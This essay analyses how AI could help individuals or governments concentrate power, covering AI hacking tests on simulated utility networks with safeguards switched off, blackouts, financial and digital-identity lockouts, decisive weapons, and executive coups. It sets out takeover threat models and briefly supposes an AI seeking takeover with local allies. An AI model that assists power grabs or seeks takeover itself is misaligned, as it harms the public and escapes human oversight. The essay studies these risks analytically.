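These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. All three models came from OpenAI. The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way to meet that threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

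The test left out several things that protect a real utility. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real defender who noticed the intrusion during a 15-hour attack could disconnect the affected machines. Zero Energy also simulated only a company network, and getting into a power company's office computers is not the same as controlling its power stations. The institute has a separate range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an industrial control system. An updated version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

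AI models have also made large gains on tests that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not reflect what the public could do. This is less reassuring about power concentration than about ordinary crime, because an executive at an AI company, or a head of state who controls one, might well be able to use a model without safeguards.

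AI hacking is more useful for seizing power than for keeping it. Intruders who blacked out a city for one night might help a coup. To coerce the city for months, they would have to keep control while engineers, who could also use AI, tried to remove them.

A government that already controls its utilities doesn't need to hack them, but AI could replace the few people in the control room who might refuse an order. During Iran's January shutdown, the authorities removed the chief executive of Irancell, a large mobile operator. Public reports said he had resisted the shutdown, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that the dispute was over how to carry it out. His replacement had close ties to the defence ministry. A shutdown needs the cooperation of so few people that a government can replace them quite easily even without AI.

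### Why rulers seldom govern this way

Cuts hurt the ruler's supporters and income as well as opponents. Iran's January blackout cost the economy an estimated 5 trillion tomans a day, or roughly $35 million, and about 10 million people depended on the internet for their living. Prakash expected the cost to force the government to restore at least some services. It soon did, but a few weeks later it began another blackout that lasted almost three months, so the economic cost restrained the government less than it had seemed to in January. War may have made the government more willing to accept the losses.

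The whitelist also shifted much of the harm onto people the government needed less. Approved companies could stay online, while people who sold goods through Instagram and Telegram "lost everything", according to a programmer quoted in *Greetings after 88 days* (Elwelly, Giles and McConaghy, 2026). Electricity and water are harder to ration by loyalty, because a police station, a hospital and a dissident's flat may all depend on the same substation.

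Power cuts also require people on the spot if local engineers won't cooperate. Ukrainian staff restored the supply by hand in 2015, and engineers could do the same if a ruler switched it off remotely. The ruler would have to guard the equipment to stop them. If a country of 10 million had 300 large substations, keeping four guards on duty at each would take 6,000 people, assuming five are needed to fill each post around the clock. That is more than the few thousand people who might be enough for surveillance-guided repression. A ruler who cut off only one region would need far fewer guards, and armed drones could do some of the guarding well before robots could make arrests. If the ruler destroyed the equipment instead, nobody could simply switch it back on, but the ruler would need willing repair crews to restore power.

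And the threat has to end for those who obey. Let q be the chance that a person loses power if they protest, r the chance that they lose it if they stay at home, L the harm that losing it would do them, and c what they give up by not protesting. The threat keeps them at home only if:

(q − r) × L > c

Suppose losing power would cost a person $1,000. If protesting raises their chance of losing it from 10% to 90%, the threat adds $800 to the expected cost of protesting. But when a ruler blacks out a whole city because 50,000 people marched, one person staying home might lower the chance of a blackout by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the threat adds just $1. It adds nothing if people expect the ruler to leave the power off whatever they do. Neighbours may press the protesters to stop, which would make collective punishment more effective, but they may also blame the ruler and join in.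 A ruler who could cut off one named person at a time would largely avoid this difficulty, because whether someone lost power would then depend on their own choice.

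## Locking people out of money and digital identity

Unlike a blackout, a lockout ties the punishment to what each person does. Suppose losing access to their accounts costs someone $1,000, the same as losing power in the blackout example. If a ruler locks out 90% of protesters and 1% of people who stay home, protesting costs an average of $890 more than staying home, compared with $1 more in a blackout.

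A ruler can also lock people out without stopping shops from trading with everyone else or posting guards at a substation. The ruler can restore access within minutes, which gives people a reason to give in. Software can apply lockouts by rule, so that someone who misses a deadline or stands in a prohibited square is banned without an official considering the case.

### The four steps

Suppose a camera photographs a woman at a banned march. The police first have to identify her, perhaps from her face or her car's number plate, and then find her accounts. Banks and phone companies usually know who their customers are, so the police can search their records, and a single query may be enough if one digital identity covers everything. Somebody then has to disable the accounts. Finally, the ruler has to tell her what she must do to get them back, and check that she has done it.

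| Step | Who has to cooperate | What AI could take over | Who might still be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Police, phone companies, informers | Matching faces, number plates and phone locations | Investigators, for people who leave little data |
| Link accounts to the identity | Bank staff, registry clerks | Searching records and telling apart people with similar names | Companies that hold the data |
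| Disable the accounts | Judges, bank lawyers, system administrators | Drafting the orders and carrying them out | Owners of the payment systems, including foreign ones |
| Set the price of restoration | Police or officials who check compliance | Calling each person, checking where they are, handling appeals | Someone to decide what counts as compliance |

People have the most chances to refuse at the third step. A judge can reject the application, a bank's lawyers can question it, and an administrator can leave it in a queue. AI could do the lawyers' and administrators' work, but replacing the judge is mainly a matter of changing the law, as Canada's government did in 2022.

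### Canada's frozen accounts

In late January 2022, hundreds of vehicles converged on central Ottawa in a protest against pandemic rules. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time, and from the next day banks were legally required to freeze the accounts of people involved in the blockades. Canadian police normally have to ask a court to freeze an account, but the emergency order removed that step.

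The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2022), a transcript of testimony by bankers and police, reports that local and provincial police then gave 15 names to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. The RCMP found others through the licence plates and company names on trucks whose drivers refused to leave. It gave financial institutions a total of 57 names of people and companies, which the banks compared with their own records. The banks also froze some accounts that the RCMP had not asked about, because transactions suggested that the customers were taking part. The RCMP knew of at least 257 frozen accounts. A public inquiry later put the total at about 280 accounts, which held roughly C$8 million.

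The banks cooperated readily. Their association's lawyer, Angelina Mason, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance that she knew of no bank that had refused to freeze an account after hearing from the RCMP. The order gave them immunity from lawsuits, so obeying was the safer choice. But the banks first saw the rules when the public did, and received only spoken guidance on how to apply them. They froze joint accounts in full, even if the other holder had nothing to do with the protest, and the order made no exception for rent or child support.

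To regain access to their accounts, people had to leave Ottawa. Police telephoned many of the people on the list before giving their names to the banks, and many said they were at the blockade and were staying. After the freezes began, some told the police that they had gone home and would not come back, and the police believed that others had left for fear of losing access to their money. Insurers also had to suspend or cancel cover for vehicles in the blockades. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) describes this requirement as a strong message to owners to take their vehicles home.

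It is much less clear how much the freezes helped to end the protest. The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) describes using the order to "strongly encourage" people to leave. *Convoy Finance* (Davis, 2022) objects that officials offered little evidence for their claims and that the effect was "likely minimal" because the measures were so brief. Between 18 and 20 February, while the order was in force, police cleared central Ottawa, arresting nearly 200 people and towing dozens of vehicles. An opinion article in The Hub points out that they already had a plan for this by 13 February, before they had the emergency powers. That same day, police finished clearing the Ambassador Bridge, a major border crossing, without freezing any accounts under the order.

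The freezes probably persuaded some people to go home, which would have made the police's work easier. But many drivers stayed after the warnings, and people still had to remove their trucks.

The courts later ruled against the government. In the first ruling, reported in JURIST's *Federal Court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024), Justice Mosley concluded that the protests did not amount to a public order emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld that ruling in January 2026 and also found that making banks disclose customers' property without a warrant breached the right against unreasonable search. The order had "effectively deputized" the banks to act for the RCMP, in a phrase quoted by the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026). The inquiry, by contrast, had concluded in 2023 that the government met the legal test. The Supreme Court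 of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, and the schedule in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) runs into May 2027.

These rulings may deter a future Canadian government, but they didn't help people during the protest, because the first one came almost two years after banks had unfrozen most of the accounts. A ruler who wanted to lock out opponents for a week could do it before the judges ruled, without having to replace them.

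### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, several small banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' deposits. Tens of billions of yuan were out of reach, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's Henan Rural Bank Scandal* (2022). When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many found that the health codes on their phones had turned red. During the pandemic, a red code meant possible infection. Anyone with one was supposed to quarantine and could not use public transport or enter public places.

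China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported an official finding that two Zhengzhou officials had decided to turn the depositors' health codes red. They asked two other officials and a manager at a city data company to carry this out. The five gave red codes to 1,317 depositors who were not ill, of whom 446 had scanned a code at a venue after arriving in Henan and 871 were outside the province. On average, each person who took part locked out about 260 people, apparently without needing to leave the office.

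Depositors complained online and to journalists, and the authorities punished all five officials, dismissing the most senior from his posts. Even so, depositors' codes kept turning red the following month, according to Sixth Tone. On 10 July hundreds of people still gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank. Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022) reported witnesses' accounts of police forcing protesters onto buses and plain-clothes men beating them. The next day the provincial regulator announced repayments for people with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,400. According to Caixin Global, the protest finally made the regulators act.

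The red codes may have kept many depositors away, since 1,317 received them and only hundreds came. They did not stop the rest, who had already lost access to their savings and had little reason to give up. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the episode showed officials could use the health code to restrict people for political convenience, and that such arbitrary restrictions fed the anger behind the national protests that November.

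The codes also depended on far more than five people, because a red code had no effect unless a guard at a station or shop refused to let the person in. China had such guards almost everywhere in 2022 because of the pandemic. Outside a pandemic, a ruler would need to recruit them, or install gates and payment systems that refused people automatically.

### Debtors and conscripts

China's courts have run a much larger lockout since 2013. If a court decides that someone could pay a debt but is evading a judgment, it can put them on a public list of "dishonest" debtors. Booking systems then reject their identity number for flights and high-speed trains. Listed debtors may also be unable to borrow money, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools.

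By the end of June 2019, according to Chinese government figures, courts had made 14.43 million entries on the list, and booking systems had blocked 26.82 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.96 million to buy high-speed rail tickets. By then, 4.37 million debtors had met their obligations, or about three for every ten entries, although one debtor can have several entries and some would have paid anyway.

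This is the best evidence that lockout can work on a large scale with few confrontations. Debtors have a clear way off the list, since those who pay what they owe can expect to be removed. A judge still has to decide who goes on the list, but software then handles most of the enforcement. However, the courts can also seize property and detain debtors for up to 15 days, and people who deliberately defy a judgment can go to prison. Nobody knows how many of the 4.37 million would have paid if travel bans had been the worst penalty they faced.

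Courts can also use the list against critics. In 2017, the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had put him on the list after he lost a defamation case.

Russia has designed a system that needs even fewer people to run it. In April 2023, after hundreds of thousands of men had left the country to avoid fighting in Ukraine, parliament approved an electronic register of everyone liable for military service. The register collects data from other government databases. A summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears there, even if the man never opens it, and he may not leave the country after that. If he has not reported to the enlistment office within 20 days of the date on the summons, he also loses the right to drive, take out a loan, or register a car or a home. No judge has to approve these restrictions. They are supposed to end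 within a day of his reporting.

The government introduced the register slowly, after repeated delays. In autumn 2025, it was sending electronic summonses in Moscow and three other regions, while the national draft aimed to take 135,000 men. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many men the bans have pushed into reporting. Moscow police still raided hostels, gyms and metro stations for draft-age men in 2025, which suggests that the army did not expect the register to be enough. A driving ban matters little to a man who takes the metro and thinks he might die at the front. A man who complies still has to travel to a barracks, where officers can stop him from leaving.

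### Sanctions on international judges

The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court are the clearest test of whether a government can lock people out without using police. The court, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, and American police cannot arrest its staff there. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. By August the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's staff, including six judges and the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, according to Newsday. *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* reports that the number later reached 11.

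The sanctions did great harm without anyone going near their targets. Judge Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and Khan's bank accounts were closed. When Khan transferred money to his former wife for their children, her account was frozen too. Officials also lost email, cloud storage and apps from American companies, according to Courthouse News Service. *'Financial death penalty'* (Asem, 2026) reports that, according to a complaint filed in New York, three judges also lost their health insurance.

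Many of the companies that cut the judges off were not American. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that a European bank may close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its business in the United States, even though the sanctions do not directly apply to the bank. In effect, the American government made banks enforce the sanctions by threatening their access to American business. A ruler who controlled a payment system that every bank needed could do the same without sending police to the banks.

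But the sanctions have not visibly changed what the judges do. The judges told reporters that their decisions would not be affected, according to The Jerusalem Post. Judges would be expected to say this, but their actions were consistent with it. On 15 December 2025, appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the court's Gaza investigation. Three days later, the United States sanctioned two of the judges in the majority.

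These targets are unusually stubborn. They have professional reputations to protect and the support of their court and friendly governments, while a shopkeeper with a mortgage has none of these. They could also hardly meet the condition for getting their access restored, since no single judge can end an investigation. The sanctions may also have had less visible effects, such as discouraging lawyers from applying for jobs at the court. Still, severe financial pressure on people whom nobody could arrest has caused a lot of hardship but no known change in a ruling.

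### Could lockout replace most arrests?

Lockout would be far more powerful in a country without cash, where wages, rent, food and bus fares all depended on one digital identity. An organiser who lost that identity could not hire a hall or travel to the next city. Friends who paid for her could lose their own access. Most organisers have jobs and families, and they could regain access just by staying at home, which is easier than paying a large debt or joining an army. The ruler could lock them out without knowing where they were or having prison space for them.

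Lockout could save a lot of manpower. In the earlier calculation for a country of 10 million, a ruler with a carefully checked list of 1,980 suspects needed about 200 officers to arrest them in a month and about 1,000 prison guards. If lockout persuaded 95% of them to give up, about 10 officers and 50 guards could deal with the remaining 99. With the unchecked list of 100,980 people, the same success rate would reduce the need from 10,000 officers and 50,000 guards to about 500 and 2,500. Lockout would also weaken the calibration dilemma, because a wrongful lockout takes up no prison cell and is easy to undo.

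The 95% is an assumption. If 30% gave up, which is roughly the ratio of debtors who paid to entries on China's list, the ruler would still need about 140 officers and 700 guards for the checked list. The share might well be higher among protesters, because many debtors don't have the money to pay, while anybody can stay at home. It would probably be lower for committed organisers than for people who just joined a march.

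AI could also remove the need for many of the people who might refuse to help. In Canada, police had to call the people on the list, and bank employees had to search their records. An AI system could call 100,000 people in an afternoon, tell each one what would happen if they stayed, and restore access once their phones showed they had gone home. If the payment system ran on the same software, no bank clerk would need to see the order.

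The threat of lockout deters only people who still have something to lose. Someone who is already locked out and does not expect to regain access loses nothing more by protesting. The ruler can restore that person's access so as to threaten it again, but that ends the punishment.

People who cannot buy anything can still hold a sit-in in a public square or take bread from a supermarket. A payment terminal can block the sale, but a guard has to stop them from leaving with the bread, and a bailiff has to evict them when they cannot pay the rent. Locking out 100,000 people might therefore avoid thousands of arrests at first but later create new work for guards, bailiffs and police, any of whom could choose not to act. If cash and barter survived, fewer people would resort to theft or face eviction, but the lockout would also have less effect on them.

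A government that already has a police force could probably replace many arrests with lockouts, leaving the police to deal mostly with people who refused to give in. The timing of robots makes little difference to this, because the banks in Canada and the officials in Henan locked people out using the software available in 2022. But if a ruler locked out so many people that they formed a crowd, a small cadre would no longer be enough to control them.

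A group that had only just seized power might also struggle to get banks to obey it. Canada's banks obeyed because the order had legal force and they expected the government to survive. A bank ordered on the night of a coup to freeze the accounts of every member of parliament would have to guess who would be in charge the next morning. Like the soldiers in Singh's theory, its managers would want to be on the winning side, so the plotters would need something besides the order to convince them that the coup had already succeeded.

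## Threatening with decisive new weapons

A group with a weapon that nobody could counter might not need its own soldiers. It could tell a government what to do, and the government's own officials would have to carry out the orders.

This kind of lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might also have to be safe from attack.

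Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, calls one way to concentrate power "overwhelming cognitive advantage". Someone with vastly more skilled AI labour than everyone else might persuade others to give up power, or quickly build a secret military force. Hadshar admits this sounds more like science fiction than an automated military coup does, but reports that some people think it could follow a big enough burst of AI-driven AI research.

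Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive advantage even against nuclear weapons. But the arsenal he imagines includes millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, built by rapidly multiplying robot factories. If a decisive weapon requires production on that scale, this route needs robots too, and a five-year delay in robots could hold it up for much of that time. Human workers could make a weapon needed only in small numbers, though more people would then know about it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were building.

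### What makes a threat work

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of compellence in the 1960s, most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A country can deter an invasion by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel an army that has already invaded to leave, it has to set a deadline, say how far the army must withdraw, and act if it stays.

For the threat to work, the target has to believe it, which is difficult if carrying it out would also hurt the holder. The target must also expect to be safe if it obeys. And the demand has to be something the target can do and the holder can check, such as "withdraw behind the river by Friday" rather than "stop being hostile."

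The inequality for blackouts, (q − r) × L > c, applies here too. Now q is the chance that the holder attacks if a government refuses, r is the chance that it attacks even if the government obeys, L is the harm an attack would do, and c is what the government gives up by obeying. Suppose the holder threatens to destroy a capital city, a loss of $1 trillion, but the government sees only a 2% chance that the holder would carry out the threat. The government should then concede at most $20 billion. A threat to destroy $50 billion of military equipment without killing anyone could justify a larger concession. If the government expects a 90% chance of attack after refusing and a 10% chance after obeying, it should be willing to give up as much as $40 billion.

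A demand to disarm is harder to enforce because a government that gives up its weapons has no protection against the next demand. If that raised r to 60%, the same threat would be worth only $15 billion.

The holder of a new weapon also cannot use it to coerce anyone while it stays secret, but revealing it gives other governments a chance to copy it, hide from it or strike first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A lead in AI is unlikely to leave such physical evidence, so the holder might have to demonstrate the weapon before anyone took the threat seriously.

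### What nuclear threats have achieved

Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a decisive weapon that any government has had. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether these weapons help states get their demands met through threats, first in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and then in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which at least one state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

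| Threats compared | Success with nuclear weapons | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear challenger and non-nuclear target, against all other threats | 16% | 33% |
| All challengers, adjusted for military balance, stakes and other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Non-nuclear targets only, with the same adjustments | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is not statistically significant, so nuclear weapons probably do not make threats less effective. But there is no sign that they help. American threats failed to free the crew of the USS Pueblo from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, and British threats did not make Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982.

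Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the punishment without losing much itself. Nuclear weapons offer neither advantage, because a bomb cannot rescue hostages or hold an island, and a state that used one over a minor dispute would lose far more than it could gain.

Other researchers dispute the finding. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva defends this result. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. For example, the database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union.

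Success rates can also hide differences in bargaining power. In an example from another post on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. The strong states get three times as much with the same success rate. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley objected that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear and non-nuclear challengers may never have been comparable.

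In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think both camps have mostly studied the wrong cases. Of the 50 threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute to nuclear-armed states, only six involved a threat to use nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser found just ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and against China in 1969, when the Soviet Union wanted it to return to border talks.

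Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by whether the target expected the threat. A government that expects a nuclear threat and still enters a crisis is probably determined to resist. A government taken by surprise has not made that choice, so a large advantage in weapons should matter more. Threats succeeded in two of the four cases they class wholly or partly as surprises.

Four cases are weak evidence, but a newly invented AI weapon would probably be a surprise too. The obvious precedent is Japan, whose government knew nothing of the American bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima. Japan surrendered nine days later, but by then its navy was ruined, the Soviet Union had joined the war against it, and it was expecting an invasion.

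### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after Hiroshima, no other country had the bomb, but the United States got surprisingly little out of its monopoly. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded almost nothing. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later credited an American ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. By 1948 communists controlled most of eastern Europe, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic weapons. An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade.

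The United States also tried to bargain with the bomb, offering in the Baruch plan of 1946 to give up its monopoly to an international agency. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. According to Bostrom, Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. Some prominent thinkers, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike before the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

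Truman never tried this, so the period is weak evidence of what a more ruthless government could have achieved. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear-armed states contains no American threat before 1964. The American arsenal was also small, at about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Bostrom thinks a first strike would be far more tempting for a country that could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, without killing anyone.

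That country might not have long to decide. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but would have built a bomb within another year or two without them. His earlier book compares six strategically important technologies, including the hydrogen bomb and the satellite, and finds that the second superpower was between one month and five years behind the first. To keep its power, the holder of a decisive weapon would therefore have to stop its rivals from catching up, by inspecting or destroying their laboratories.

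A small group would have had an even harder time than the American government. Katja Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the bomb, but a few of the people involved could hardly have done so by themselves. They would have needed aircrews, mechanics and factory workers, any of whom could have refused. AI that designed and operated the weapon could remove much of that check, but it would not stop the group's members from turning on one another. In Bostrom's example, if 60 of 100 conspirators can push out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can push out the remaining 25.

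### The air war on Iran

The attack on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was a test of what precise weapons could do to a government. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. President Trump told the Revolutionary Guards to lay down their weapons and urged Iranians to take over their government. The attackers also bombed the Guards, the Basij and the police, and Israel later struck security personnel at neighbourhood checkpoints.

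The regime survived. In March, Asadzade wrote in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (2026) that there had been no mass protests since the attack and no credible reports of significant defections. Asadzade gives several reasons. Power in Iran is spread across many institutions, which quickly organised daily rallies and sent the Basij onto the streets. The bombing made many people care more about safety than politics, and talk of redrawing Iran's borders stirred nationalism even among the government's critics. The January crackdown must also have left fewer people willing to protest. Reuters found that even at the height of the strikes, investigators were still summoning people for questioning, including a 21-year-old student who had filmed the protests.

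The demand was also a poor one by Schelling's standards. Iran's leaders could not expect to be safe after handing over the government, so they had little reason to obey.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was injured in the strike that killed his father, succeeded him. He has not appeared in public since and communicates in writing or through deputies. In July Iran's foreign minister said he had never met Mojtaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. Yet Azizi (2026) described Mojtaba as consolidating power in *Tehran Games* on 5 December.

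By then each side was trying to compel the other to back down. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran said it would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until the Americans accepted seven conditions, including an end to the blockade. The two governments had signed a memorandum in June, but by 23 November talks had stalled and they were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In September they had discussed reopening the strait in return for an end to the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Neither had given way by early December.

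Iran is an imperfect test because it could retaliate with missiles, drones and attacks on tankers, whereas a group with an unanswerable weapon would not face retaliation. But Iran's ability to retaliate does not explain why the police and the Basij kept working for a government whose leader had just been killed.

### One concession or daily government

Threats work best when the weapon's holder wants one visible thing, such as a signature, a withdrawal or the release of a prisoner. But governing requires people to collect taxes, settle disputes, run hospitals and break up protests every day. Suppose officials make 100,000 decisions a day that matter to the holder, and quietly disobey in 5% of them. They would disobey 5,000 times a day, and nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over any one of those decisions.

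AI could find many of those 5,000 by reading the officials' records. The holder would then need punishments small enough to use every day, such as dismissal, lockout or arrest, and people or machines to carry them out. 80,000 Hours argues that even a group that seized the most powerful government in the world might be far from making all the important decisions, because no single institution makes them now.

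A decisive weapon would probably be more useful as a deterrent. An AI company that could threaten devastating retaliation might deter its government from arresting its executives or taking its computers, and then seek power in other ways. This would be much easier to achieve, since the government would only have to leave the company alone. But the company would have to protect whatever the weapon depended on, such as data centres. Azizi reports that in November Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's national security council, warned that data centres in the Gulf would be legitimate targets if full-scale war resumed.

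### Threatening leaders and keeping their officials

Precise weapons could avoid some of the problems of nuclear ones. If someone had a weapon that could kill a named minister and nobody else, they would lose little by carrying out the threat, and it would be much easier to believe. The minister would also bear the harm personally, and a politician who would risk a city to defend a principle might be less willing to risk their own life.

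The holder could then leave the existing government in place and give orders to its leaders. Something like this happened in Venezuela after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Trump warned the new leader, Delcy Rodríguez, that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Within a month her government had agreed to let the United States sell tens of millions of barrels of Venezuelan oil, begun freeing political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to private companies. This is probably the best recent evidence that a threat to leaders can produce more than one concession. However, the United States had warships off the coast and much to offer in return, and Rodríguez may have wanted some of the changes anyway.

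Denmark shows how this kind of rule can break down over a longer period. On 9 April 1940, with German troops crossing the border and bombers over Copenhagen, the Danish government surrendered within hours. It stayed in office, and for three years Danish officials and police did most of the work of running the country. Then strikes and sabotage spread, and in August 1943 Germany demanded measures that included the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped functioning. When the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews that October, many Danish police ignored those fleeing or helped them, and more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden. In 1944 the Germans arrested much of the police force and sent about 2,000 officers to concentration camps.

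Germany had soldiers in Denmark throughout, so someone who held a new weapon but had no troops there might have lost control sooner. Ruling through existing officials does not remove the check that human enforcers provide. The weapon's holder does not have to recruit enforcers but must rely on someone else's, who may resent the arrangement and can still refuse orders.

The weapon's holder might find willing helpers instead. In the discussion of Grace's post, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Another replied that local rebels had joined the Spanish in huge numbers. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI trying to take over could find local allies too. A human ruler with a decisive weapon could do the same, but those allies would expect a share of the power, and the ruler would still depend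 on them to control the streets.

The alternative is to threaten every police officer individually. Small armed drones could do this if they could follow thousands of people indoors and tell a refusal to obey from an honest delay. Drones that capable could do much of the work of robot police, so a ruler who needed them would have to wait for something close to a robot force.

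## Taking power through offices, wealth and persuasion

The police already obey whoever holds the presidency, so a new president does not have to bribe or threaten them. Someone who wants unchecked power could therefore win an office and then remove its limits, keeping the country's existing enforcers instead of replacing them. Most recent democratic breakdowns have happened this way. The political scientist Milan Svolik calculated in *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) that elected leaders, rather than soldiers, brought about roughly four in five of the breakdowns since 2000.

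Political scientists use the term "backsliding" for an elected leader's gradual removal of checks on their power. If AI mainly makes backsliding easier, robots may have little effect on when power becomes concentrated.

### An executive coup with AI

Forethought illustrates the danger with an imagined head of state:

1. The leader moves all advanced AI development into a new government agency, citing national security, and gets sole access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
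2. The AI workforce writes messages and runs influence campaigns that win landslide victories for the leader's party.
3. The leader uses it to watch the population and take selected opponents to court.
4. It carries out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure. The leader blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
5. With public opinion on side and few checks left, the leader dissolves the legislature and sets up a new governing body.

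Until the last step, soldiers and police only have to do their ordinary jobs. Most of the earlier steps are legal or look legal, and the most obvious crime, the cyberattack, doesn't require any people who might leak it.

The court cases in the third step would rely on legal powers that governments have but lack the staff to use fully. If a tax office can audit only one return in 200, most opposition donors will never be audited. With AI auditors, a leader could have the returns of every donor, journalist and judge examined, and many of those returns would probably contain a real mistake. Each case might be legally sound, even though the leader's supporters had made the same mistakes and were not taken to court.

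Forethought also expects AI to cause turmoil through job losses, international rivalry and bitter new disputes, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Researchers have linked this kind of turmoil to coups and democratic backsliding.

The first step looks like the hardest, because the leader would have to take the technology from several companies and keep everyone else from using it while the legislature and the courts could still object. Superhuman strategists are much less useful to a leader if the opposition has them too, since its own AI could answer the messages, defend people in court and perhaps trace the cyberattack. Forethought therefore recommends sharing these capabilities widely, including with legislators and oversight bodies.

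### Influence without an army

Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three dynamics that could concentrate power. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, for example through a military coup. Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can influence or bypass institutions. Epistemic interference would stop most people from understanding what is happening and organising against it, perhaps because AI development is secret or their AI advisers are biased. Experts disagree about which matters most, and Hadshar is especially worried about combinations.

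In one of Hadshar's invented scenarios, the American government puts AI development under a nine-seat council. A company called Apex holds three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, thousands of small recommendations have tilted every major decision in favor of Apex and a second company, so the two have no need to take over the council by force, although they could.

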